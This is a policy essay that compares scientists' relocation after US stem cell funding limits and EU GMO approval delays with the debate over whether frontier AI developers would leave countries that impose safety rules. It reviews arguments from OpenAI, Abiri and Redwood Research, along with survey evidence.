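# Research relocation after restrictive biotechnology rules as a precedent for AI

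## The rules at issue and the ways researchers can respond

When a government proposes that developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) prove a system safe before they train or release it, people often reply that the developers will move to another country. Restrictive biotechnology rules have prompted the same warning, and two cases serve as precedents. In August 2001 the United States limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and many people feared that American scientists would leave for countries with looser rules. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF decided to move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, after more than a decade of slow and contested European decisions on genetically modified crops.

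Whether these cases are a useful guide to AI depends heavily on what the rules restricted. The American rules limited what public money could pay for, while the European rules mainly limited what a company could sell or plant. A laboratory has different reasons to leave under each, and different things to gain.

### Federal money for stem cell research

A human embryonic stem cell (hESC) is a cell from an early embryo that can become any type of cell in the body. Scientists hope to use these cells to test drugs and to grow replacement tissue, such as insulin-producing cells for diabetic patients. Removing the cells destroys the embryo, which is about a week old or younger. If all goes well, the cells keep dividing in culture and form a cell line, and a laboratory can send batches of it to colleagues, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) explained. The embryos come from fertility clinics,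 which produce more of them than their patients use. Johnson and Williams (2008), in *Stem Cell Research*, cite a survey that found nearly 400,000 frozen embryos in American clinics, of which patients had set aside about 11,000 for research.

One destroyed embryo can therefore supply many laboratories for years, and most scientists who work with hESCs never need to handle an embryo. American policy came to depend on the distinction between deriving a cell line and using one.

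Congress acted first, attaching a rider to the fiscal year 1996 law that funds the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research. It has renewed the rider, known as the Dickey–Wicker amendment, every year since. The amendment bars the NIH's parent department from funding the creation of embryos for research, or research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to serious risk. It applies only to federal money. *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004), a report by President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, describes such research as "neither prohibited nor supported and encouraged" at the federal level. The University of Wisconsin team that reported the first human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) in 1998 relied largely on private money from the Geron Corporation, a biotechnology company, and the university's alumni research foundation.

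Congress had written the rider before anyone had isolated an hESC, and its text did not make clear whether the NIH could fund work on cells that someone else had already derived. In January 1999 the department's general counsel, Harriet Rabb, concluded that it could, because a stem cell is not an embryo. The NIH then drew up the *National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Research Using Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2000), which took effect on 25 August 2000. The guidelines barred grants for deriving hESCs but allowed grants for research on them if someone had derived the cells without federal funds, from frozen embryos that fertility patients no longer needed and had donated without payment. A scientist who broke the terms risked losing the grant or, in the worst case, all eligibility for federal assistance.

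This policy never led to a grant. The department, now under the Bush administration, postponed the review group's first meeting, scheduled for 25 April 2001, while it reconsidered the policy. Scientists seem to have expected the uncertainty. According to press reports cited by Johnson and Williams, there were only three applications, and one of the applicants had withdrawn.

On 9 August 2001, Bush announced that federal money would support research on existing hESC lines, where "the life and death decision has already been made" (Bush, 2001, *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research*). It would not support the derivation of new lines or any research on them. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, contrasts this with the previous year's guidelines, under which a laboratory could have derived a new line with private money and then studied it with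 an NIH grant. Under Bush's policy, the laboratory could still do both, but only with non-federal money.

Bush spoke of more than 60 existing lines, and the NIH later counted 78 as eligible. But many of these were little more than frozen stocks, and owners had to characterise the cells and negotiate contracts before shipping any. Federally funded scientists could obtain only 12 lines by the autumn of 2003 and 21 by 2008.

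Whether the 2001 policy was a restriction depends on what it is compared with. It was more permissive than earlier practice, since the government had never before spent public funds on research involving human embryos, according to the President's Council on Bioethics. But it was more restrictive than the 2000 guidelines, which scientists had been expecting to use. Accounts that say the United States "cracked down" in 2001 rely on the second comparison. Research with private or state money stayed legal under federal law. Some states restricted the work, and others funded it.

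The research was legal, but that helped a university scientist without a rich backer less than it might seem. The NIH, as Levine points out, pays for most basic biomedical research at American universities, and its 2005 research budget was about $28 billion. A field the NIH will not fund has to look hard for other money. The policy lasted until 9 March 2009, when President Barack Obama issued an order that removed the cut-off date. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), the Dickey–Wicker amendment still barred federal money for deriving new lines.

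### How the European Union approves a genetically modified crop

A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose genes breeders have altered by genetic engineering. EU law uses a broader term, genetically modified organism (GMO). SeedQuest's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2003) gives the EU definition as an organism whose DNA has changed in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination.

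Growing such a crop commercially in the EU requires an authorisation, and the procedure for getting one is long. The European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation* describes the steps. The company applies to the authorities of one member state, which write an assessment and send it to the other states and to the Commission, the EU's executive. If any of them objects on grounds of risk, the Commission asks the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for a scientific opinion. The Commission then drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it by qualified majority, a threshold that gives larger states more weight. Quite often there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, and it goes to an appeal committee that votes under the same rule. If that committee also deadlocks, the Commission decides. A first authorisation lasts at most ten years.

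GM food and animal feed follow a similar path. According to *EU Authorisation of GM Food*, a guide from Ireland's food safety authority (FSAI), they can be authorised only after a favourable risk assessment from EFSA. This bears directly on the AI debate because it puts the burden of proof on the applicant, and the authorities can keep a product off the shelves without showing that it is dangerous.

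A favourable assessment is necessary but has never guaranteed approval, because governments then vote as they like. From the late 1990s, approvals stopped because of how governments used this power or declined to use it. No law announced the halt, which Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe as a political decision by the member states to approve no more GMOs until a stricter system was in place. In a communication of January 2004, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Commission Pushes for GMO Green Light* (2004), the Commission acknowledged that it had granted no authorisations since October 1998, apart from some foods under a simplified procedure.

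The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European side denied before the WTO's panel that any moratorium existed. The panel found a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, with undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications at issue, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US Trade Representative's page on the dispute. August 2003 is only the month in which the WTO set up the panel, and the halt continued until 19 May 2004.

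Syngenta's application for Bt11, an insect-resistant sweet corn, ended the moratorium. When the states' representatives voted on it in December 2003, six countries were in favour, six were against and three abstained. The Council of Ministers, which then had the role that the appeal committee has now, could not agree either, so the Commission made the decision itself and approved the corn. Scott, in *Euro GM moratorium ends*, reported this as the first new approval since mid-1998. The approval did not give European farmers a new crop to plant. Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004) shows that it covered imports of canned or fresh corn, and that grain from the same maize had been entering Europe legally since 1998.

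The rules have since changed in two relevant ways. Since 2015 a member state has been able to ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop on its territory for reasons unrelated to safety, such as farm policy or town planning. On 17 June 2026 the EU also loosened its rules for plants made with newer gene-editing methods, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants with small changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once regulators have verified this, while the rest will stay under the GMO rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* adds that the new law covers imported plants as well as European ones, and that it will not apply until two years after it enters into force.

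### Three kinds of rule

The American and European rules differ in what they attach to, and this affects what anyone can gain by leaving.

A funding condition limits what public money may pay for but leaves the activity legal. The Dickey–Wicker amendment, the 2000 guidelines and the 2001 policy were all funding conditions. They applied to the grant, regardless of where the cells came from. The lines that Bush made eligible included some in Sweden, India, Israel and Australia, but a line derived in any of those countries a month later was as ineligible as one from California. A scientist who emigrates to escape a funding condition gains whatever public money the new country offers, but no new legal freedom, because the research was already legal at home.

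An activity rule applies to work done within a territory, such as a laboratory experiment or a field trial. The EU also has activity rules for GM crops, since anyone who wants to release a GM plant into the environment, even on a trial plot, first needs official consent. The American states that restricted embryo research had activity rules as well. Moving the work across the border removes the obstacle completely and immediately.

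A market-access rule applies to whatever people sell or use in a territory, wherever it was made. The EU's approval requirements for GM food and for seed for commercial planting are rules of this kind. Syngenta needed permission to sell its sweet corn in Europe even though the corn would arrive in cans from abroad, and it would have needed permission wherever its laboratories were. A company that cannot sell to the farmers around it may still prefer to move near farmers who will buy. That brings it closer to a better market, but the rule still applies to anything it tries to sell in the territory it left.

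These kinds of rules can overlap in practice. Universities that take federal grants, for example, often apply the attached ethical standards to all their research, including work funded by private donors, so a funding condition can work a little like an activity rule inside the institution.

### Four responses

Relocation here means moving the research itself (people, equipment and projects) to another jurisdiction. It is one of several responses to a restrictive rule that are often grouped together as researchers "leaving." Roger Pedersen, a stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, relocated when he took his laboratory to the United Kingdom in 2001, though he had decided to go before Bush's speech. A company that moves its legal seat or nominal headquarters while its scientists stay where they are has not relocated in this sense.

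Substitution means staying in place and finding a lawful way around the restriction. California voters helped their scientists do this in 2004 by approving Proposition 71, which promised state money for research that federal grants could not fund. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) conclude in *Growing Stem Cells* that scientists at elite American universities developed other sources of funds, and that collaboration with colleagues in less restrictive countries was another way to keep contributing. Such collaboration is close to relocation, because part of the work may happen abroad even though the American scientist does not move.

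Market withdrawal means stopping the development or sale of a product for the regulated market while continuing the research. BASF did this in 2012 when it gave up on selling its Amflora potato in Europe.

The last response is to abandon the line of research. A laboratory with no private donor might have switched from hESCs to adult stem cells, which the NIH supported with few restrictions. Abandonment is the hardest of the four responses to observe because a project that nobody starts leaves no record, unlike a famous scientist's emigration, which newspapers report.

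Some of these responses are regulatory arbitrage, the practice of arranging where or how one operates so as to fall under lighter rules. Relocation is the best-known form, but a laboratory that keeps a separate, privately funded room for its new cell lines is also practicing it. That may be enough under a funding condition. An activity rule applies however the work is funded, so the laboratory can only comply, move or stop.

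### What a safety rule for frontier AI would ask

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of developers build these models using very large amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Developers need compute both to train a model, which means adjusting it on enormous quantities of data until it performs well, and to run it for users afterwards.

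Under most law, a company may make and sell a product until somebody shows that it does harm. A rule that places the burden of proof on AI developers would reverse this. Before taking a certain step, the developer would have to present evidence that the model is acceptably safe, and a regulator could refuse permission if the evidence was inadequate, without having to show that the model was dangerous. The EU already treats GM food this way. The American stem cell rules placed no such burden on researchers, since the objection to hESC research was moral and no safety test could have answered it.

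Whether a requirement to prove safety is an activity rule or a market-access rule depends on when developers must meet it. A requirement to prove safety before training is an activity rule because it governs what happens in data centres within the territory, so a developer could avoid it by training the model elsewhere. A requirement to prove safety before release is a market-access rule if it covers every model offered to users in the territory. A developer who moved abroad would still have to meet it or give up those users.

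## Three views of what the two cases show

People draw three lessons for AI from stem cell research and plant biotechnology. Some conclude that strict rules drive research abroad, and that AI developers would leave sooner than biologists did because they can move more easily. Others think few researchers left because of the rules, and that a company's warning that it will leave is weak evidence that it would. Still others think the biotechnology record hardly matters, because a frontier AI company could not leave the United States even if it tried.

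Each view combines claims from people who were mostly talking about their own field. The university deans of 2001 and the farmers' representatives of 2012 were not discussing AI, and AI companies usually argue from their own circumstances.

### Strict rules drive research out

The argument runs as follows.

1. Other countries can host the work, and some are eager to.
2. A strict rule makes the work slower, more expensive or less certain at home.
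3. Once the difference is large enough, researchers go where the work is easier. Pedersen did so in 2001 and BASF in 2012.
4. AI developers can choose where to work more freely than biologists could.

If all of this is true, a country that adopts strict safety rules for AI will lose the industry. It will also lose its say over how safely anyone builds the technology, since the work will go on elsewhere.

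American scientists argued for the first three premises in the summer of 2001. Pedersen announced on 16 July that he would move to the University of Cambridge. According to Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001), he wanted to continue his research "with public support." In April he had to stop deriving new cell lines on his own campus for the time being, even though the work was privately funded. Haile Debas, the dean of his medical school, said Pedersen wanted a place where he could work with less difficulty. Mary Hendrix, a University of Iowa cell biologist who testified before the Senate the week of the announcement, called the loss tragic for science.

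Lawrence Goldstein, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, said that one departure might lead to many. Morale was already low among people who wanted to work on human embryos, he said, and an exodus could follow if the federal government stayed out of the field for years while promising results came from Britain. His forecast depended on how long the restriction lasted as well as on how strict it was.

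Britain was also recruiting. The House of Lords had agreed in January 2001 to allow therapeutic cloning, the creation of cloned embryos as a source of cells for treatment. The Medical Research Council, the main public funder of British medical research, quickly arranged a grant for Pedersen under a scheme that offered leading foreign researchers up to £1 million without a detailed proposal. The council had already helped to bring another stem cell researcher from Harvard to Oxford, and it told Times Higher Education that several more had contacted it. People who expect AI developers to leave can point to this as a pattern in which governments recruit researchers whose work is restricted elsewhere.

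In the German case, Manfred Nuessel, the president of Germany's association of farming cooperatives (DRV), called BASF's move "disastrous for Europe as a location for agricultural industries" in January 2012, the day after the company announced it. CHEManager's *German Farm Group Regrets BASF's GMO Move To U.S* (2012) reports that he wanted a political and social climate in which biotechnology companies did not have to take their activities abroad. Besides the approval rules, he blamed constant protests and activists who had repeatedly destroyed fields of GM crops.

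EU approval rules apply to a seed wherever its developer has laboratories, so it is not obvious why they would push research out of the EU. According to Deutsche Welle's *Giving in?* (2012), EuropaBio, the industry's trade association in Brussels, said that research jobs were going to the places where companies produce biotechnology products. If that is right, a market-access rule can indirectly cause a country to lose its laboratories. Plant scientists in Europe also feared a slower loss, with young people avoiding a field that restricted what they could do.

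AI companies supply the last premise, that their field can move easily. In February 2025, OpenAI responded to a British government consultation on whether developers may train models on copyrighted works. One option under discussion would have let copyright owners opt out. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) called AI development "inherently international" and said that firms choose where to train based on clear rules, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance. It warned that "complex, expensive compliance requirements will give AI developers incentives to train models elsewhere."

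OpenAI also said that investment in data centres would go to countries with friendlier rules and that researchers would follow, because talent gathers where developers train models. It had chosen Britain for its first foreign office in 2023 and had a small research and engineering staff there, which it said would be hard to expand if Britain became less competitive. Most of this concerns future growth. A company can shift its development abroad by putting its next data centre in another country, without closing anything or making a visible departure like Pedersen's.

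OpenAI was writing about copyright, but its reasoning would apply to any activity rule that makes training costly, including a requirement to prove safety first. In the same response, OpenAI objected to extending British copyright law to models trained in other countries. The company was warning that developers could avoid the law by training elsewhere, and such an extension would have prevented that. OpenAI also predicted a form of market withdrawal, in which developers would probably give the British market a lower priority if Britain demanded more disclosure about training than other countries did.

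The year before, OpenAI had given a similar warning about California's Senate Bill 1047, which aimed to reduce the risks of advanced AI models. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the sponsor that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere." The company wanted federal policies instead of state ones. Its warning was therefore about people leaving California, even if they only moved to another state such as Texas.

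Companies also give reasons other than regulation for a possible move. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic warned that American firms might have to relocate operations overseas if the country could not supply enough energy. It also called for standards that would make developers more open about their work. Anthropic evidently thinks that AI operations can move, but it does not conclude that governments should avoid regulating them.

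#### Two meanings of regulatory arbitrage

OpenAI has used the phrase "regulatory arbitrage" to describe an advantage from uneven enforcement rather than from relocation. In March 2025, while the White House's science office was gathering advice for a national AI plan, OpenAI (2025) sent it a list of China's strategic advantages. One was China's ability to benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states" that were passing their own AI laws. OpenAI reasoned that a state can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the burden falls mostly on the American companies.

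In this scenario, American developers stay where they are but slow down, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The United States' share of the field shrinks even though no one leaves. Preventing companies from moving abroad would not stop this decline, and counting emigrants would not reveal it. Determining whether strict rules cause a country to lose its lead therefore requires looking at what happens to the researchers who stay, as well as how many leave.

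#### The careful version

Some people who favour regulation also worry that it could drive companies away. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to report on their development, and possibly licences for developers. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though none spoke for an employer. The paper lists "regulatory flight" as an open problem, because a safety regime could defeat its own purpose if it gave AI companies a reason to move to places with lighter rules.

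As a remedy, Anderljung and colleagues suggest regulating the models that people in a jurisdiction can use. Few users would emigrate to get a different model, and companies want to serve those users, so developers would have to comply wherever they were based. Scholars have described a "California effect" and a "Brussels effect," in which companies voluntarily follow Californian or EU rules even outside those places.

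The remedy, a market-access rule, covers only part of what the paper proposes. Anderljung and colleagues also expect that developers may one day have to assess a model's risks before they train it. A rule about which models the public can use does not cover a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally. They also wrote in 2023, before the EU passed its AI Act, and reasoned about incentives with little experience of how developers behave under binding safety rules.

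The remedy is also weaker for a small country. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, treats the risk of companies leaving as one of the more serious objections to regulating frontier AI in the United Kingdom, because the British market is relatively small. A company might give up its British customers even if it would never give up its American ones.

Writers use the term "regulatory flight" in different ways. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organisations drop AI projects or never begin them, uses it for a decision not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. That could mean relocation, market withdrawal or abandonment, which have very different consequences for the country that made the rule. If the developer relocates, a rival gains a laboratory, but if it abandons the project, nobody builds the system, which may be what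 the regulator wanted.

### Warnings of flight are weak evidence

Sceptics argue that the biotechnology exodus was small or had causes other than the rules. They also argue that people who warn of such departures usually have something to gain if a government believes them. Together, these claims suggest that legislators should not change a safety rule much in response to warnings that AI companies will leave.

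The historical claim about stem cells comes from scholars, including Furman, Murray and Stern, who studied what scientists did after 2001. If they are right that scientists could turn to other funding and foreign collaborators, many of those whom Goldstein feared losing had an easier option than emigrating. As early as July 2001, an official of the Association of American Medical Colleges told Times Higher Education that academics might leave for pharmaceutical companies, which had their own capital. That would have been a loss to the universities, but the scientists could have stayed in the country.

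In the view of environmental groups, BASF had spent years developing crops for people who did not want them, and it left when it accepted this. Dirk Zimmermann, an agriculture expert at Greenpeace, told Deutsche Welle that GM foods had no chance in Europe for the foreseeable future. Adrian Bebb of Friends of the Earth called it a good day for consumers and farmers, and hoped that Europe would now turn to greener farming that the public would accept. A 2009 estimate put opposition to genetically altering crops at about 80 percent of the German public.

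BASF gave a similar explanation. Stefan Marcinowski, a member of its board, said that most consumers, farmers and politicians in many parts of Europe did not accept the technology, and that it made no business sense to keep investing in products only for that market. If customers were the problem, the company might well have left even under a quick and lenient approval system, and we could learn little about safety rules from the case. But Marcinowski also named politicians, who voted on the approvals. Because public opinion works partly through regulation, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

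The claim about motives has also come up in AI policy. Scott Wiener, the California senator who sponsored Senate Bill 1047, dismissed OpenAI's warning as a "tired argument," according to ANSA (2024). PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that he also complained that the company's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill." If a specific clause would make it impossible to train models in California, one would expect the company to name it.

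Debas and Hendrix had an interest in federal funding, but Pedersen did leave, so an interested party can still be right. The sceptics would do better to argue that a warning does little to help a legislator tell which companies intend to leave. A warning is easy to make and may change the law, so companies will make one whether or not they intend to leave.

#### *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the most developed version of the sceptical case as it applies to AI. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win a race for AI. He rejects the three assumptions he thinks this belief depends on: that a head start in AI lasts, that oversight slows developers down a good deal, and that winning the race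 makes a country safer.

According to Abiri, people who assume that regulation slows innovation say that compliance takes money from research, reviews delay products, and talent and capital leave for places with fewer rules. Their evidence for the last claim includes a survey in which 43 percent of British technology founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country. The survey does not show how many moved, or whether any research would have moved with the headquarters.

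Abiri responds in part that technology companies do better in some places for reasons other than regulation. He follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag behind the United States mainly to shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. A founder who leaves Berlin for San Francisco may be looking for investors, in which case lighter AI rules would not have kept the founder in Berlin.

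He also argues that good rules can attract companies. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox," a scheme in which firms test new products under supervision. Firms in the scheme got to market 40 percent faster than firms going through ordinary authorisation, and one study found that they raised 15 percent more funding. American drug regulation stayed in place but became quicker. After Congress set the regulator deadlines and let it charge companies fees, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A predictable procedure lets a company plan, and Abiri thinks the same would hold for AI.

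Developers can escape strict rules only by moving somewhere with laxer ones, so China's rules matter to the argument too. China has required security assessments for public AI services since 2023, and the Chinese technology company Baidu reportedly had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed one. Abiri concludes that the lawless competitor described in these debates is largely a myth.

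Some of this evidence is indirect. The sandbox figures measure funding and speed, and firms admitted to such a scheme may already be better than average. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, including cryptocurrencies. He accepts that some rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking regulation after the financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year on the estimate he uses, and small banks suffered most. He concludes that the design of a rule matters far more than whether there is one.

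Abiri also misreads an opponent, OpenAI. He cites its March 2025 submission as a warning that regulatory arbitrage will push AI development into countries with minimal oversight, but the passage is about China gaining from American state laws. He therefore answers OpenAI's actual worry mostly outside his reply to the fear of relocation, when he argues that a lead in AI does not last. He notes that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular public ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

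This partly supports the sceptics, because if rivals catch up within months, a country gives up little by taking a few months to check a model. But Abiri attributes the catching up partly to researchers who change jobs often and take their know-how with them. If knowledge crosses borders that easily, it seems the field could also re-establish itself abroad, which weakens the sceptics' case.

Abiri thinks the belief in the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That may explain why people repeat the warning, but whether it is true still depends on the evidence about relocation.

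### Frontier AI could not leave the United States

One view is that AI companies will stay even if everything the alarmed scientists said in 2001 was true, because frontier AI depends on things that biologists did not need. The main statement of this view is *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 essay by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The essay grants that American AI companies might one day want to leave the country, and names strict federal safety regulation as one possible reason. To escape the American government's control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad, including its model weights (the numbers produced by training that make a model work). Moving its headquarters and renting American data centres from abroad would not be enough, since the government could still enforce its wishes through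 the data centres' owners.

A frontier AI developer would find it hard to move its resources out of the United States. Microsoft, Amazon and Google provide most of the data centres that frontier developers use, and nearly all of their AI data centres are in the United States, though Redwood Research found no good estimates of where every company's compute is. A developer that left its chips behind would struggle to replace them, because chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software and the US government could pressure them. It would also lose its American investors and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. Individual employees could leave, but their knowledge would probably not be enough to compete with the companies that stayed.

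The essay then argues that the government would use its existing powers over exports and foreign transactions to stop a move, and that no company could prepare a move in secret. It compares the likely reaction to the one Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, would face if it announced a move to Canada. Officials of both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, so a president would face great pressure to act. Redwood Research concludes that companies are unlikely to be able to leave even if they strongly want to, so threatening to leave should give them no leverage against regulation.

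Since then, the US government has shown that it is willing to restrict where American AI goes. By July 2026 the Trump administration had told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). Stopping a whole company from leaving would be a much larger step, but it would serve a similar aim.

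Customers may also tie companies to the United States. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a company that moved abroad would still want to sell to Americans.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where readers thought its argument was too confident in places. One pointed out that the US government was allowing chip sales to China while data centres went up in the Middle East. Another said that today's hardware will matter less in two years than where companies install new chips. A third noted that Mistral, a French AI company, already hires staff from American developers without objection from the US government. The author replied that staff can probably leave, but would not take the company's lead with them without its money, chips and intellectual property. Another reader thought finance alone would settle the matter, citing venture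 investment of $340 billion in the United States in 2025 against $58 billion in Europe.

The argument also applies only to the United States. Political will, chips and capital keep a company there, but they do not keep it in Britain or Germany. They may even draw work away from those countries. An American developer that disliked a British rule could move its researchers in Britain to the United States, and the US government would have no reason to stop it. So one can consistently think that frontier developers cannot escape American rules and that Britain should worry about driving them out. The argument also does not address OpenAI's complaint about China, that American companies would stay in the United States and fall behind.

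### Four questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

1. **How many stem cell scientists left the United States?** Pedersen's move shows that a restriction can help to push out a leading researcher. Goldstein feared something much larger. If many followed, strict rules look dangerous even when they only withhold public money, whereas if few did, the sceptics have a case in which a widely expected exodus failed to happen.

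2. **What did BASF move, and why?** Nuessel spoke of companies being forced abroad, and Greenpeace of a product with no future in Europe. It matters whether research went to North Carolina or mainly a headquarters title, and whether BASF would have stayed if approvals had been quick but shoppers and farmers had still refused the crops.

3. **What makes a field able to move, and does frontier AI have those traits?** OpenAI describes developers who can choose among countries each time they build or train. Redwood Research describes companies that depend on millions of chips in one country. Both descriptions could be accurate, if new projects are easy to place abroad and existing ones are hard to shift.

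4. **Could a government stop a frontier AI company from leaving, and would it?** No one tried to stop Pedersen or BASF, so the two precedents cannot answer this. The answer depends on what the law allows, and on whether a government that had just imposed a strict safety rule would also be prepared to keep an unwilling company at home.

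## How many stem cell scientists left the United States after 2001

### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

Roger Pedersen's move is the best-known relocation of the period, and it began before the policy usually blamed for it. In autumn 2000, Pedersen spent a short sabbatical at the University of Cambridge while the British Parliament was debating embryo research. He offered to help Sir Keith Peters, the head of Cambridge's clinical school, who was taking part in the debate. Peters replied that Pedersen could come and work at Cambridge. Pedersen later told Vaughan (2012), a writer at Stanford's stem cell institute, that he had thought Peters was joking. He was also hoping for good news at home, since he was one of the few scientists who had applied for an NIH grant under the August 2000 guidelines.

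Soon after Pedersen returned to San Francisco in early 2001, someone from NIH headquarters telephoned to say that the agency was ending his application. He then began to think seriously about England. A University of California scheme that matched a contribution from Geron paid for all his stem cell work, and he considered the sum adequate. But he worried about relying on one company, particularly as Geron most wanted stem cells from cloned human embryos, which his laboratory could not make. His father had owned a sawmill that closed when its main customer went out of business, and Pedersen thought his laboratory was in much the same position.

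Federal money also affected the privately funded part of his work. Universities charge part of their running costs to federal grants, and nobody was sure whether embryo research could go on in a building that those grants helped to maintain. Some of his work stopped that spring because of this doubt. According to *Chilly climate freezes talent* (Phillips, 2004), he had to leave his campus laboratory and work elsewhere. He told Phillips that he had to choose between strong support in Britain and "the prospect of sitting on my hands for the next few years."

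American policy was therefore a cause of Pedersen's move. In the spring of 2001, he faced a cancelled application, an unclear rule about buildings, and no date for settling either.

Pedersen moved to a country with stricter rules on the research itself. Under a British law of 1990, a scientist needs a licence from a national authority for any project that uses human embryos, may not keep an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and commits a crime by working without a licence. American federal law put no such limits on privately funded work. But Britain allowed the research and offered better public funding for it, so his move does not fit the argument that strict rules alone drive scientists away.

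The United States lost more than Pedersen's laboratory when he left, because he also helped to organise a stem cell centre in Cambridge after arriving there in September 2001. The centre opened with £16.5 million, and Hunter reports in *UK to open stem cell center* that Pedersen expected to attract leading American researchers to it. But the recruits he singled out when looking back in 2012, Austin Smith and Fiona Watt, had both already been working in Britain.

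Pedersen spent a sabbatical year at Stanford from 2012 and returned to the United States in 2018, according to a tribute that the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute published after his death. The federal government had lifted the restriction nine years before his return, so ending a temporary rule may not bring back a laboratory that left because of it.

### The moves to Singapore

By 2004 people were talking about Singapore as a second destination. Ronald Green, a bioethicist at Dartmouth College, told Phillips that frustrated American researchers were looking there, among other places. Singapore had opened Biopolis, a $287 million government-funded research complex that concentrated on stem cells, the previous November. Philip Yeo, the official behind the recruiting drive, called himself "a people snatcher" in Time's *Stem Cell Central*.

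The best-known Americans he recruited were Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, a married couple who studied the genetics of cancer in mice. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, they moved to Singapore in 2006 after 22 years at the NIH's National Cancer Institute. They named restrictions on stem cell funding among their reasons. California Stem Cell Report's *Why Whales Migrate* (2006) adds two reasons unrelated to embryos, shrinking grants and curbs on commercial activities such as consulting.

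Copeland and Jenkins also considered Stanford, and said they would have gone to California if the state's new stem cell funding had been available. California Healthline's *Singapore Draws Stem Cell Researchers* notes that lawsuits were holding it up. The two scientists stayed in Singapore for about five years. In 2011 they moved to a hospital research institute in Houston, which recruited them with help from a Texas state fund for cancer research, according to Newswise.

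Other recruits are weaker evidence of an exodus. Edison Liu, another former National Cancer Institute scientist, ran Singapore's genome institute, but he studied the genetics of cancer, which the federal policy did not restrict. Bio-IT World's *Ed Liu on Singapore Science and Jackson Lab Priorities* (2011) covered his departure from Singapore, just after Copeland and Jenkins left. Edward Holmes and Judith Swain of the University of California, San Diego, took senior posts in Singapore in 2006 but kept working part-time in San Diego.

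Several of the famous scientists were British, so they do not belong in a count of Americans. Alan Colman, who had helped to clone Dolly the sheep, headed Singapore's stem cell consortium and then left for King's College London. Loo's *Singapore biotech drive loses star Dolly-creator scientist* mentions a World Bank criticism that Singapore relied too much on "footloose" scientists. Singapore still benefited from their work after they left. According to its research agency, A*STAR, Liu's successor, Ng Huck Hui, was a stem cell specialist who had joined the institute in 2003 and whom Liu had trained for leadership.

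None of these Americans was known for hESC research. Among the scientists discussed here, Pedersen is still the only prominent hESC researcher who moved abroad mainly because of federal policy. But reporters follow famous people, and few would have noticed if thirty junior researchers had taken jobs in Stockholm or Melbourne. Finding such moves requires evidence about the whole field.

### What stem cell scientists said they would do

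In September and October 2005, Levine invited 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes to complete an online survey, and received 365 usable replies. A few months later he surveyed biochemists and physiologists who did not use stem cells, and received 1,029 usable replies. He asked both groups to rate, from one to ten, how likely they were to leave their institution within three or four years.

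Among heads of laboratories, 34 percent of the stem cell scientists gave a score of six or more, compared with 21 percent of the others. Levine then used a regression to estimate the effect of state policy while holding constant age, tenure, and where the scientists were born and educated. He also controlled for anything about restrictive states that would put off all biomedical scientists, such as low salaries. After these adjustments, working in a state that restricted embryo research or cloning was associated with a score about 1.1 points higher for stem cell scientists. Scores were somewhat lower in states that supported the research, but that difference could have been due to chance.

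The 1.1 points measure the effect of state rules, many of which were activity rules. The survey cannot measure the effect of Bush's policy because every respondent lived under it. It is therefore better evidence that a laboratory ban makes people want to leave a state than that a funding condition makes them want to leave the country.

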